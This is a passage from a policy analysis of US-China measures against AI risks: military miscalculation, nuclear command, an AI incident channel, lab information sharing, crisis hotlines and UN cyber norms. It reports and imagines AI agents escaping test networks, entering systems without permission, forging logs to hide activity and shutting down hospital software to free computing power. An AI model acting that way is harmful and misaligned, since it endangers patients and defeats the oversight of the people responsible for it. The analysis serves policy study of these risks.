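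AI could provide that kind of check in a crisis over Taiwan. It could compare a Chinese exercise with many earlier ones and list ordinary explanations for the activity in satellite images. It could also examine a suspicious recording for signs of forgery, or trace a drone's route and show that it began to drift when it lost its connection. Human analysts already do all of this, but they can rarely check every source before a commander needs an answer.

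Faster analysis can also leave more time for decisions. If software does two hours of work in five minutes, a commander gains almost two hours to think or call the other side. Whether commanders use the time that way depends on how much they fear being attacked first. A government whose forces could survive a strike can risk waiting, and it could write the delay into its rules, for example by requiring evidence from a separate source before anyone acts on an alarm. It could also assign a second team, or use a second model, to make the case for an innocent explanation.

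These checks work only if they are independent. Asking a second AI model adds little if it is similar to the first, because both may make the same mistakes. Some decisions also leave no time for checks. A ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and navies have used automatic defences for decades because people are too slow. The argument for slower decisions is much stronger when commanders are considering a strike on a base on the Chinese mainland or on Guam, because waiting an hour may do little harm and a mistake could start a war.

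Armed forces may have time to get these rules right. Perry World House notes that militaries are slow to absorb AI, and that this matters more than how fast the technology changes. An agreement made now could cover systems that officers will spend years learning to use. The danger is that both sides could rush to adopt them in a crisis.

Better information could prevent some errors, as a clear warning might have done on the *Vincennes*, but people sometimes have to overrule a faulty machine, as Petrov did. Whether AI makes miscalculation more likely overall therefore depends on choices that the two armed forces have not made public. The argument that AI raises the risk is strongest where a fast first strike would bring a large advantage. The argument that it lowers the risk depends on commanders who can safely wait and who know from practice when their systems fail.

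### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point, so in this case outsiders do not have to rely on the American account alone.

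Biden and Xi's promise not to give AI control over nuclear weapons was fairly easy to make. Sullivan said that neither country had been about to do so, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He presented the statement as a good place for the two leading AI powers to start. It includes no way to verify compliance. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to reject the idea of algorithms that launch nuclear weapons, but have not yet formally committed to forgoing them.

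The joint statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep full control and still order a strike because an AI warning system had reported an attack that was not happening. The statement does not address the quality of that warning or how long the president has to consider it. American policy at the time went further. Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that Biden's administration held that a human should remain "in the loop" both for informing and for carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Extending the joint statement to cover the information behind a decision would address false alarms more directly, but each side would then want to know something about the other's warning systems, which are among each country's closest secrets.

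A government might also be tempted to drop the promise. Payne cites experiments in which threats of nuclear attack seemed more credible when backed by an automated system, because people had less power to stop an attack. A leader who feared that an enemy doubted his resolve could see an advantage in automation. The statement would make automating embarrassing, which has some value, but it could not prevent it.

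The readout is weaker on other military uses of AI. The leaders said they should develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner", a standard almost any programme could meet. A war over Taiwan would probably begin with conventional weapons, which this weaker wording covers.

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 goes further by including conventional operations. According to his full remarks in AsiaOne, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no major operation should begin without human involvement. The word "major" probably excludes a single drone on patrol or a ship's automatic defences, which are the systems most likely to cause a small incident that could grow into a crisis.

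### The three-leader meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on the same day, at the three leaders' first summit together. Their joint *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) does not mention AI. The first three of its four points concern United Nations reform, oil products and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

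Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and five nuclear powers, including China, Russia and the United States, repeated it in January 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month. The dialogue is new, but the leaders gave no date for it and named nobody to run it. The declaration also contains no steps to limit arsenals or manage the risks of existing weapons.

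The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to begin such talks, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment, but no directives are public. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told the Associated Press that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

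New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The American and Chinese governments last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, though they have since met quietly about American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing.

The three countries also want different things. Trump said the Chinese had offered to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing". In his statement before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. The omission could be a sign of flexibility, or he may have wanted a friendly text for a summit he was hosting.

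AI might be an easier subject for these talks than warhead numbers. The three governments could discuss how to keep AI errors out of early-warning systems without first agreeing on how many weapons each may have. Perry World House thinks agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than most agreements on either one alone, partly because companies have already published some of the standards for testing AI. Discussing tests would reveal less than inspecting a secret warning system.

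Such talks would still depend on the wider US-China relationship. China chose not to continue the 2023 nuclear talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, and another dispute over the island could stop the new dialogue when the risk of miscalculation was growing.

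## Would an incident channel and other bilateral promises work?

Of the six bilateral measures on AI or military crises, the US and Chinese governments have publicly agreed to two, the incident channel and a memorandum on military crisis communications. The other four are proposals or topics that one side expects to discuss. Past American agreements with China and the Soviet Union suggest that such measures are most likely to work when each side can see whether the other is keeping its word, and when officials have practised using them before a crisis.

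### The incident channel

Bessent proposed the channel in New York on 20 September 2026 as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky reported. Both governments endorsed the idea within a week, but it is unclear how much they settled. In an interview published on 3 October, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought the Chinese government would agree, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). He may have recorded the interview before the summit or meant the detailed procedures. In November he still gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

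*中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), said in late September that the incident channel was still a concept and that no Chinese official had clearly taken it on. According to the commentary, the main dispute was over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. The Chinese side wanted reciprocal rules so that the United States could not set the threshold alone.

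The threshold matters because minor incidents are common. The commentary cites CLTR, a British research group that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems getting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. If each government reported every case, the other would soon stop reading the messages. But if the channel covers only threats to national security, officials may spend the first hours, when a warning would be most useful, arguing about whether a case qualifies. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points out that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond.

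A reporting threshold based on effects would be easier to apply than one based on causes, because an official could apply it before anyone knew why an AI agent had acted. The two governments could agree to report any AI agent that enters a computer system in the other country without permission and is still running, or that disrupts a hospital, power grid, bank or telephone network there.

Some dangerous AI errors would probably never reach the channel. Huxiu recounts a CNN story, published two days before the New York session, about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless. The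 Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

The commentary suggests that this near miss led to the channel, but the only evidence is that the near miss came first, and American officials were already preparing for the AI talks in early September. The channel would not have helped much, because the Americans did not know they had anything to report until the senior analyst objected, and afterwards they had good reason to keep quiet. A second reader stopped the operation, and each military has to arrange that kind of check for itself.

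### Laboratories that police themselves

In early September, an anonymous source told Reuters that the US government had suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The idea makes sense because laboratories often see misuse before governments do. A laboratory that bans a gang from its chatbot could warn others to look for the same people.

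Neither government has announced an agreement on this. Such an agreement would suit the American approach at home, where the government reviews new models only if companies volunteer them. According to Brown, Bessent said in the October interview that people at the laboratories must accept responsibility, although the administration reserves the right to intervene if a company goes ahead despite safety concerns.

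The companies have little reason to trust each other. American officials wanted to use the same talks to complain about distillation, and an American laboratory would be warning companies it accuses of copying its models. A warning can also reveal how a company detects misuse, which would help anyone trying to avoid detection.

Chinese law is another obstacle. Rules in force since September 2021 require makers of software and network equipment to report newly found flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid people in China from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory might therefore be unable to warn Anthropic about an unrepaired flaw in someone else's software. An American laboratory would worry that a flaw it reported to a Chinese company would reach Chinese intelligence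 before anyone had repaired it.

Companies could still share less sensitive information, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses or samples of malicious code. Anthropic already publishes some of this, so Chinese defenders can use it without an agreement. Publication can also influence officials. Bessent said the disclosure that a Kimi model had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic helped convince the Chinese government of how powerful the technology was, though no Chinese official has confirmed his account.

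### Craig Mundie's version

Stan reported that a more specific version of the laboratory proposal, from the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, was also circulating before the September summit. The columnist Thomas Friedman described the best-known form of Mundie's idea in *The New York Times* in September 2025. Under this plan, the United States and China would build a "trust adjudicator" into AI systems. This software would check what a system is about to do against the law and widely shared moral rules, and block anything that fails.

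This plan would prevent harm, whereas a warning can only limit it. An agent's own software would stop it from shutting down a hospital's computers, even if its maker had lost track of it. Neither government is publicly known to have adopted the plan.

The two governments would first have to agree on the rules. They could plausibly agree to ban disabling hospitals, but the Chinese government would also want the adjudicator software to block political content that American law protects. Each government would also suspect that software designed partly by the other contained a backdoor. A short list of forbidden actions, which each country enforces with its own software, would avoid both problems, but anyone running an open-weight model could still remove the software.

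### Comparing tests before release

Bessent expects the AI Dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. MacCarthy and Schonander would include ways to keep a model inside a safe environment during tests. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt a safety practice because it finds the practice useful, whether or not the other does the same. The two sides would not need to bargain, and neither could accuse the other of breaking a promise, but either could drop the practice whenever it became inconvenient.

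Exchanging methods for testing models could help a laboratory find a danger it had missed and help both governments agree on what counts as a dangerous result. But it wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the results. The US government also could not promise that every American model had passed a given test while its reviews remained voluntary.

The Trump administration also wants to keep the exchange from growing into common rules. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Paul Triolo wants a more ambitious mechanism, in which the two governments would define red lines for AI-enabled hacking, biological threats, military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think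 that is too ambitious until the two sides trust each other a little more.

A useful pilot would require little trust, because neither country would have to reveal anything about an unreleased model. American and Chinese testers could run the same hacking test on the same open-weight model, which both can download, and compare their scores. If the scores differed widely, the testers would learn that their methods did not measure the same thing.

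### Keeping powerful models from non-state actors

After the May summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the government's statement, in its account of the September summit, that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (quoted by Lonergan). No protocol text is public.

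Open-weight models are the obvious difficulty. According to Brown, Bessent also said in the October interview that Chinese models were perhaps 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, had no guardrails, and could be used anywhere in the world. He said the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". If officials in Beijing now agree, they may restrict the riskiest releases for their own reasons. But MacCarthy and Schonander expect the Chinese government to see an American demand for such restrictions as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

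The United States would also have to justify its own policy. Anthropic shares its restricted Mythos model with defenders through Project Glasswing, which had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026. No Chinese institution belongs to it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. It would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a protocol that asked Chinese companies to stop sharing powerful models while American companies shared theirs with everyone's defenders except China's.

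The two governments might agree on smaller steps. Each could require its companies to protect unreleased models from theft, check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking or biology tools, and test open-weight models before release. Each could also promise to tell the other if criminals stole a powerful model. These steps could at least delay the spread of the next, more dangerous model.

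### The memorandum on military crisis communications

In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on strengthening crisis communications and preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's statement had few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders.

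The memorandum could deal with the accidents that the incident channel is least suited to, such as a drone that loses its connection near a warship. For example, officers could agree on a radio signal that means "this aircraft is out of control" and on how far to stay away from it. The public statements do not say that the memorandum will cover AI or drones.

The two militaries already have ways to talk, so another document will not necessarily help. They agreed on a direct telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. In August 2022 China cancelled several regular military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two sides did not restore most contacts until after Biden met Xi in November 2023. Although the rules for encounters were in place, the Pentagon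 counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

### An invented case: an escaped agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in California on a Friday evening. The agent escapes the test network, and by Saturday afternoon, China time, copies are running on rented servers in several countries. One copy enters a hospital group's computer system in Hangzhou. To free up computing power for its assigned task, it shuts down the programs that schedule operations and display scans. Surgeons cancel operations, and ambulances go to other hospitals.

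A milder incident already happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during the company's internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, EconoTimes reported.

The hospital staff notice first, and they probably suspect a criminal gang. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical systems as little as one hour to report a serious incident, so officials in Beijing could know about the disruption that afternoon. The American company might take much longer to discover what its agent has done, especially if the agent hides it. The Jerusalem Post reported that the nearly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by forging logs.

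As Bessent described the channel, the United States would call if an American model had caused a serious incident. In this case, the Americans don't yet know about the harm and the Chinese don't yet know that the model is American, so neither side calls. The company's legal duties might not help either. California's 2025 AI safety law gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

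The channel would work better if the victim could also use it to ask whether an attack came from the other country's AI. Chinese officials, for example, could send the American side the attacking servers' addresses. The US government could pass these to the main AI companies, one of which might recognise its own agent. The American side would have to reply within, say, six hours, even if only to say that it was still checking.

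Each government needs a duty desk staffed at all hours by technical experts, with a list of people to wake. Bessent and He lead the talks, but neither would be the right person to read a server log during an incident. The US desk would need contacts at every large AI laboratory. The Chinese desk would have to be able to reach the internet regulator, the police and the health authorities without waiting for a senior leader's permission.

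A useful first message could be short. It would include the company and model, when the agent escaped, the addresses it was using, and how to recognise and stop it. Neither side would have to hand over the model or explain how it worked. The company's lawyers might still object because the message would be evidence in a lawsuit. Chinese officials might hesitate to reveal which hospital software had failed, since American spies could exploit the same weakness.

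Chinese officials who receive a warning about an "accident" must judge whether it was an attack. The warning helps them only if governments are more likely to send one after an accident than after ordering an attack.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials initially see a 50 percent chance that the United States disrupted the hospitals on purpose. They also believe the US government would report 80 percent of accidents and would falsely report 20 percent of attacks as accidents.

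Imagine 100 such events, 50 accidents and 50 attacks. The accidents produce 40 warnings and the attacks produce 10. So 10 of the 50 warnings come from attackers, and a warning lowers the chance of an attack to 20 percent. The other 50 events pass in silence, and 40 of them are attacks, so silence raises the chance to 80 percent. The same results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

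After a warning: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

After silence: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of an attack after a warning | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20% | 80% |
| Attackers warn as often as the careless | 50% | 50% |
| The company notices only half its accidents in time | 33% | 57% |
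| Attackers rarely send a convincing warning (5%) | 6% | 83% |
| Officials start at 90%, as in a crisis over Taiwan | 69% | 97% |

If attackers warn as often as careless companies do, a warning won't help Chinese officials distinguish an attack from an accident. This could happen if a government knew that investigators would trace an attack to it anyway, because it would lose little by calling the attack an accident. A government that hoped to stay hidden would have good reason not to warn, since the warning would reveal that an American system was responsible.

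The sender can make a warning more convincing by including something an attacker would not want to give away. Instructions for stopping the agent are the best example, because they end the attack if they work. Chinese technicians can test them within minutes, without having to trust the sender.

A channel can also make silence more dangerous. Without one, Chinese officials would not expect a call and would read little into not getting one. Once both governments have promised to report accidents, the US government can look guilty if it stays silent because an American company hasn't noticed that its agent escaped. Chinese officials who allowed for slow detection would be less alarmed, as the third row shows. The two governments could build this allowance into the rules by agreeing not to treat silence as evidence of guilt until the victim has asked and received no answer.

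The assumption that governments report 80 percent of accidents may also be too generous. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. A government embarrassed by an accident may hope that nobody will trace it.

Even a good warning is less effective in a severe crisis. If Chinese officials already thought an attack 90 percent likely, the same message would lower their estimate only to 69 percent. The channel is therefore most valuable in ordinary times, when it can stop an accident from starting a crisis.

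### Calls that nobody answered

The main worry about any line to Beijing, judging by past crises, is that Chinese officials won't answer. After the aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats and officers spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. In February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

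When China refused to talk in 2023, the two defence ministries had already had a direct line for about 15 years, so the refusal was not due to a lack of equipment. Chinese officers have little authority to discuss a crisis before the party's leaders have settled on a position. Some Chinese strategists also think that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China. The refusal suggests that the Chinese government treats a conversation partly as a favour, which it can withhold to show displeasure.

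These cases are only a rough guide to an AI accident, because in both the Americans wanted to talk about a confrontation between the two countries. An alert about an escaped agent would instead give Chinese technicians information they needed. They could act on a written message without anyone in Beijing agreeing to a call, so the channel should carry text first, with conversations arranged later. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, likewise report that experts see room for designated crisis protocols despite the mistrust.

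### What worked with the Soviet Union

The hotline between Washington and Moscow also carried text. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct teletype link the following June. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk that a hurried interpreter would make a mistake. Operators exchanged test messages every hour.

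The hotline's best-known early use was during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. He used the hotline to explain the flight to Soviet leaders so they would not mistake it for American entry into the war. An AI alert would serve much the same purpose. Johnson's message was believable partly because Soviet forces nearby could watch what the aircraft did.

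A US-Soviet agreement signed in September 1971 is even closer to the incident channel. The two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the explosion of a nuclear weapon, and agreed to use the hotline for urgent messages. The agreement had no inspectors and did not limit any weapons, but it did define the kind of event that required a message, which the 2026 statements do not.

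The incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 covered the everyday behaviour of American and Soviet warships, which had been following each other at close range, pointing guns and sometimes colliding. It banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, required standard signals, and set up a yearly meeting at which naval officers reviewed the previous year's incidents. Those meetings survived several political crises, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the mid-1980s John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said that incidents were far less frequent than they had been in the 1960s and early 1970s. Even so, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

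Ship captains could see at once when another ship came too close, so they knew whether the other side was keeping this agreement. Both navies also wanted to protect their own crews. The United States and China share a similar interest in preventing accidents with AI agents, but these are harder to observe. A hospital, for example, may never learn whose agent broke its computers. The yearly review is worth copying because the technical evidence about an AI accident may take months to collect.

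*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking" between the two governments. The Soviet precedents support this recommendation. The hotline's operators practised every hour and the naval officers met every year, so neither group was dealing with strangers when something went wrong.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support others who did. Obama's officials had been preparing sanctions over such thefts, which gave the Chinese government a reason to agree before Xi's visit. The promise did not cover ordinary spying, such as the theft of records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office.

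The best public data on what followed come from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 groups it suspected of operating from China. The number of networks they broke into fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten a month by May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, and to American indictments and public exposure of Chinese hackers, as factors in the decline. Some groups may just have become better at hiding.

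CrowdStrike, another security company, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into at least seven American companies in the three weeks after the promise was announced. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. Chinese officials denied it.

The agreement probably helped hold down commercial hacking for a year or two, but it did not cause most of the fall. Under the agreement, ministers from the two countries met three times on cybercrime by December 2016. The first Trump administration replaced those meetings with a new dialogue, which held one session in October 2017 and then lapsed as relations worsened.

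The 2015 promise was easier to check than most of those on AI because it covered one kind of theft, and private companies could see break-ins on their customers' networks. The threat of sanctions also gave China a reason to comply, while the incident channel has no such penalty. But a government that reports an accident loses some face without having to give up a valuable source of stolen technology, as the ban on commercial hacking required.

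### Which promises anyone could check

None of the 2026 measures comes with inspectors, but people could check several of them without any.

| Measure | Who could check it | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both duty desks, by sending unannounced tests | Staff answer tests within an hour, and real alerts arrive before the news does |
| Laboratory warnings | The companies that receive them | A laboratory blocks an attacker because of a rival's warning |
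| Mundie's adjudicator | Independent testers with access to the software | Agents from both countries refuse the same forbidden actions |
| Comparing tests | Any capable laboratory, using an open-weight model | American and Chinese testers get similar scores |
| Protocol on non-state actors | Anyone, for open-weight models; only governments and companies for closed ones | New open-weight releases refuse dangerous requests and are hard to alter |
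| Military memorandum | The two armed forces | Commanders take calls during a dispute as well as in calm periods |

Checking whether a government reports its accidents is harder, because outsiders can't count the ones it hides. Company disclosures offer a partial check. If an American laboratory publishes an account of an agent that entered a Chinese network, Chinese officials can see whether they received an alert and how long it took. American officials could make fewer of these comparisons, since Chinese companies have published far fewer such incidents. The two governments could reduce the imbalance by giving their companies the same deadline for reporting accidents abroad.

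None of these checks would work against a deliberate attack. A government could tell the truth about a dozen small accidents to make a later lie more believable. Officials should therefore never treat the channel as their only evidence. Victims would still need their own investigators and records that an agent cannot forge, such as copies of logs kept on a separate machine.

It will be hard to tell whether the channel has prevented any crises, so drills are a quicker test. By the end of its first year, both governments should be able to name the desks that run it, publish a definition of a reportable incident, and say how many test messages they exchanged and how fast the replies came. If an AI agent from one country then causes serious damage in the other, and its owner knows but sends no message, the channel has failed.

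## Can wider agreements do what two governments cannot?

A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not help a bank in Barbados if an escaped American AI agent got into its computers. When asked at a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI laboratory should have to pay in such a case and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency (allAfrica, 2026).

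António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has made the general case for wide membership. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he argued that AI and its risks cross borders, so governments have to coordinate globally as well as protect their own citizens.

Others think the two leading AI powers must agree on terms first. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An agreement among the other 191 UN members would leave out about 90 percent of that computing power. Participants at a July forum described in the same paper doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantive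 that autumn unless the two powers cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

Wider agreements would help more with hacking than with military miscalculation or misinformation. A gang can attack from any country and an AI agent can run on rented servers in several, so two governments cannot deal with hacking alone. A misread drone near Taiwan is mainly a problem for the armed forces in the area, and rules with 193 signatories would add little to a good arrangement between them. False content also crosses borders, but the American and Chinese governments already disagree about what to stop, and other members would bring their own definitions.

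### The main measures compared

| Measure | Risks covered | US and Chinese participation | Legal force | How anyone watches compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN cyber norms and Global Mechanism | Cyberattacks | Both | Voluntary | Governments accuse each other in public |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Cyberattacks and false content, but no military uses | Both attend; the US opposed the panel's appointment | None | No obligations to watch |
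| World AI Cooperation Organization | AI safety in general; mostly access to AI | China only | A treaty, with no known limits on AI | No public system |
| Summits on military AI | Miscalculation | Both endorsed the 2023 text, neither the 2026 text | Voluntary | No system |
| US-led declaration on military AI | Miscalculation | US only | Voluntary | Signatories meet to compare practice |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Miscalculation | The US opposed it; China appears to have abstained | Not binding | No system |
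| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Part of miscalculation | Both | Undecided | Undecided |
| Paris Call | Cyberattacks and accidents | Neither | Voluntary | Signatories promise to publish some test results |
| Guterres's proposed framework | Guterres has raised all three | Neither has publicly committed to it | Undecided | Proposed independent oversight |

None of these measures obliges either country to limit its AI, and none has inspectors. They are weak largely because of how governments adopt them. When every member must agree, the United States and China can safely take part, because either can block a text it dislikes. A majority vote can produce a stronger text, but the countries that voted against it will probably ignore it. A small group of willing countries can move fastest, but usually without the United States, China or both.

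### Why both powers accepted the cyber norms

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all members to follow them. Under these norms, a state should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its emergency computer-response teams. It should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyberattacks, and it should help other countries defend their infrastructure against attack when they ask.

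Each government got something it wanted. American officials had pushed to protect infrastructure in peacetime. The Chinese and Russian governments had long wanted the UN to handle the subject. The 2015 report also said that governments should substantiate their accusations against other states, and Chinese officials can cite that sentence whenever the United States blames China for an attack without publishing its evidence. The norms do not prohibit spying, so neither side had to give it up.

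The wording of the infrastructure norm leaves large gaps because it covers only activity that intentionally causes damage or disrupts a service. The Volt Typhoon intrusions have caused no outages, so a Chinese lawyer could argue that even a proven intrusion of this kind broke no norm. The norm also would not cover harm caused by an escaped AI agent, because nobody intended it.

For more than 25 years, governments discussed these questions mostly in temporary groups, according to interface's *From launch to delivery*. In July 2025, after four years of work, they agreed by consensus to create a permanent body (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). All 193 UN member states launched it in March 2026 as the Global Mechanism. It inherits the eleven norms and a directory of national contacts for cyber emergencies, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT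 security*.

The UN Global Mechanism takes every decision by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that one early meeting ended without agreement even on an agenda or on who would help run the talks. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements at the first full session, from 20 to 24 July. Western governments have generally preferred to carry out the existing norms. Smaller working groups were due to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

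The directory may be the most useful part for AI accidents. More than 100 countries have named contacts, and the UN sends them test messages to check that they reply. If an American AI agent entered a Kenyan hospital's network, American officials could use the directory to reach the right Kenyan office without creating a new channel. Washington and Beijing could also use it to send other countries the technical details they send each other, so that those countries could shut down copies of the agent running on their servers.

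Binding treaties on cybercrime exist, but the United States and China have favoured different ones. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention of 2001, which helps police in member countries obtain electronic evidence from each other. China never joined it, but signed the UN cybercrime convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign that day. Both treaties could help police catch a gang that uses AI, and American and Chinese police would benefit if their countries belonged to the same one.

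### The UN's panel, dialogue and divided vote

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give all governments a common account of the evidence. The panel's 40 members include American and Chinese experts. The US government objected to the panel and in February 2026 was one of two governments that voted against the appointments, while 117 voted in favour.

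The panel warns in its first report that the software tasks AI agents can complete are doubling in length or difficulty roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The lack of recommendations makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but also leaves them with no rules to follow.

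Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The US government sent a White House adviser, who spoke mostly about AI adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues report that consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments prioritized help with building AI capacity and most other groups prioritized safety.

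That difference matters for any bargain on safety, because a government without powerful models of its own has little to gain from promising to test them but much to gain from computing power and training. Rich countries could offer both in return for cooperation against hackers. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so it has little time to arrange such an exchange.

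UN members can also split over a text that requires very little. In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Kommersant reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47, citing the UN.

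The American and European delegations objected to the draft, which excludes military uses of AI and would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together. Two years earlier, in 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI and a Chinese-led one on building capacity. Both passed without a vote, and each country supported the other's resolution. Those resolutions were as general as the draft, so the later split probably has more to do with who proposed the draft and who would lead the discussion than with a dispute about AI's dangers.

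### China's own initiatives

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 is one of the few international texts to address false content directly. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. But a government could use the clause on internal affairs against an accurate foreign report, and the initiative has no procedure for deciding who has broken its terms.

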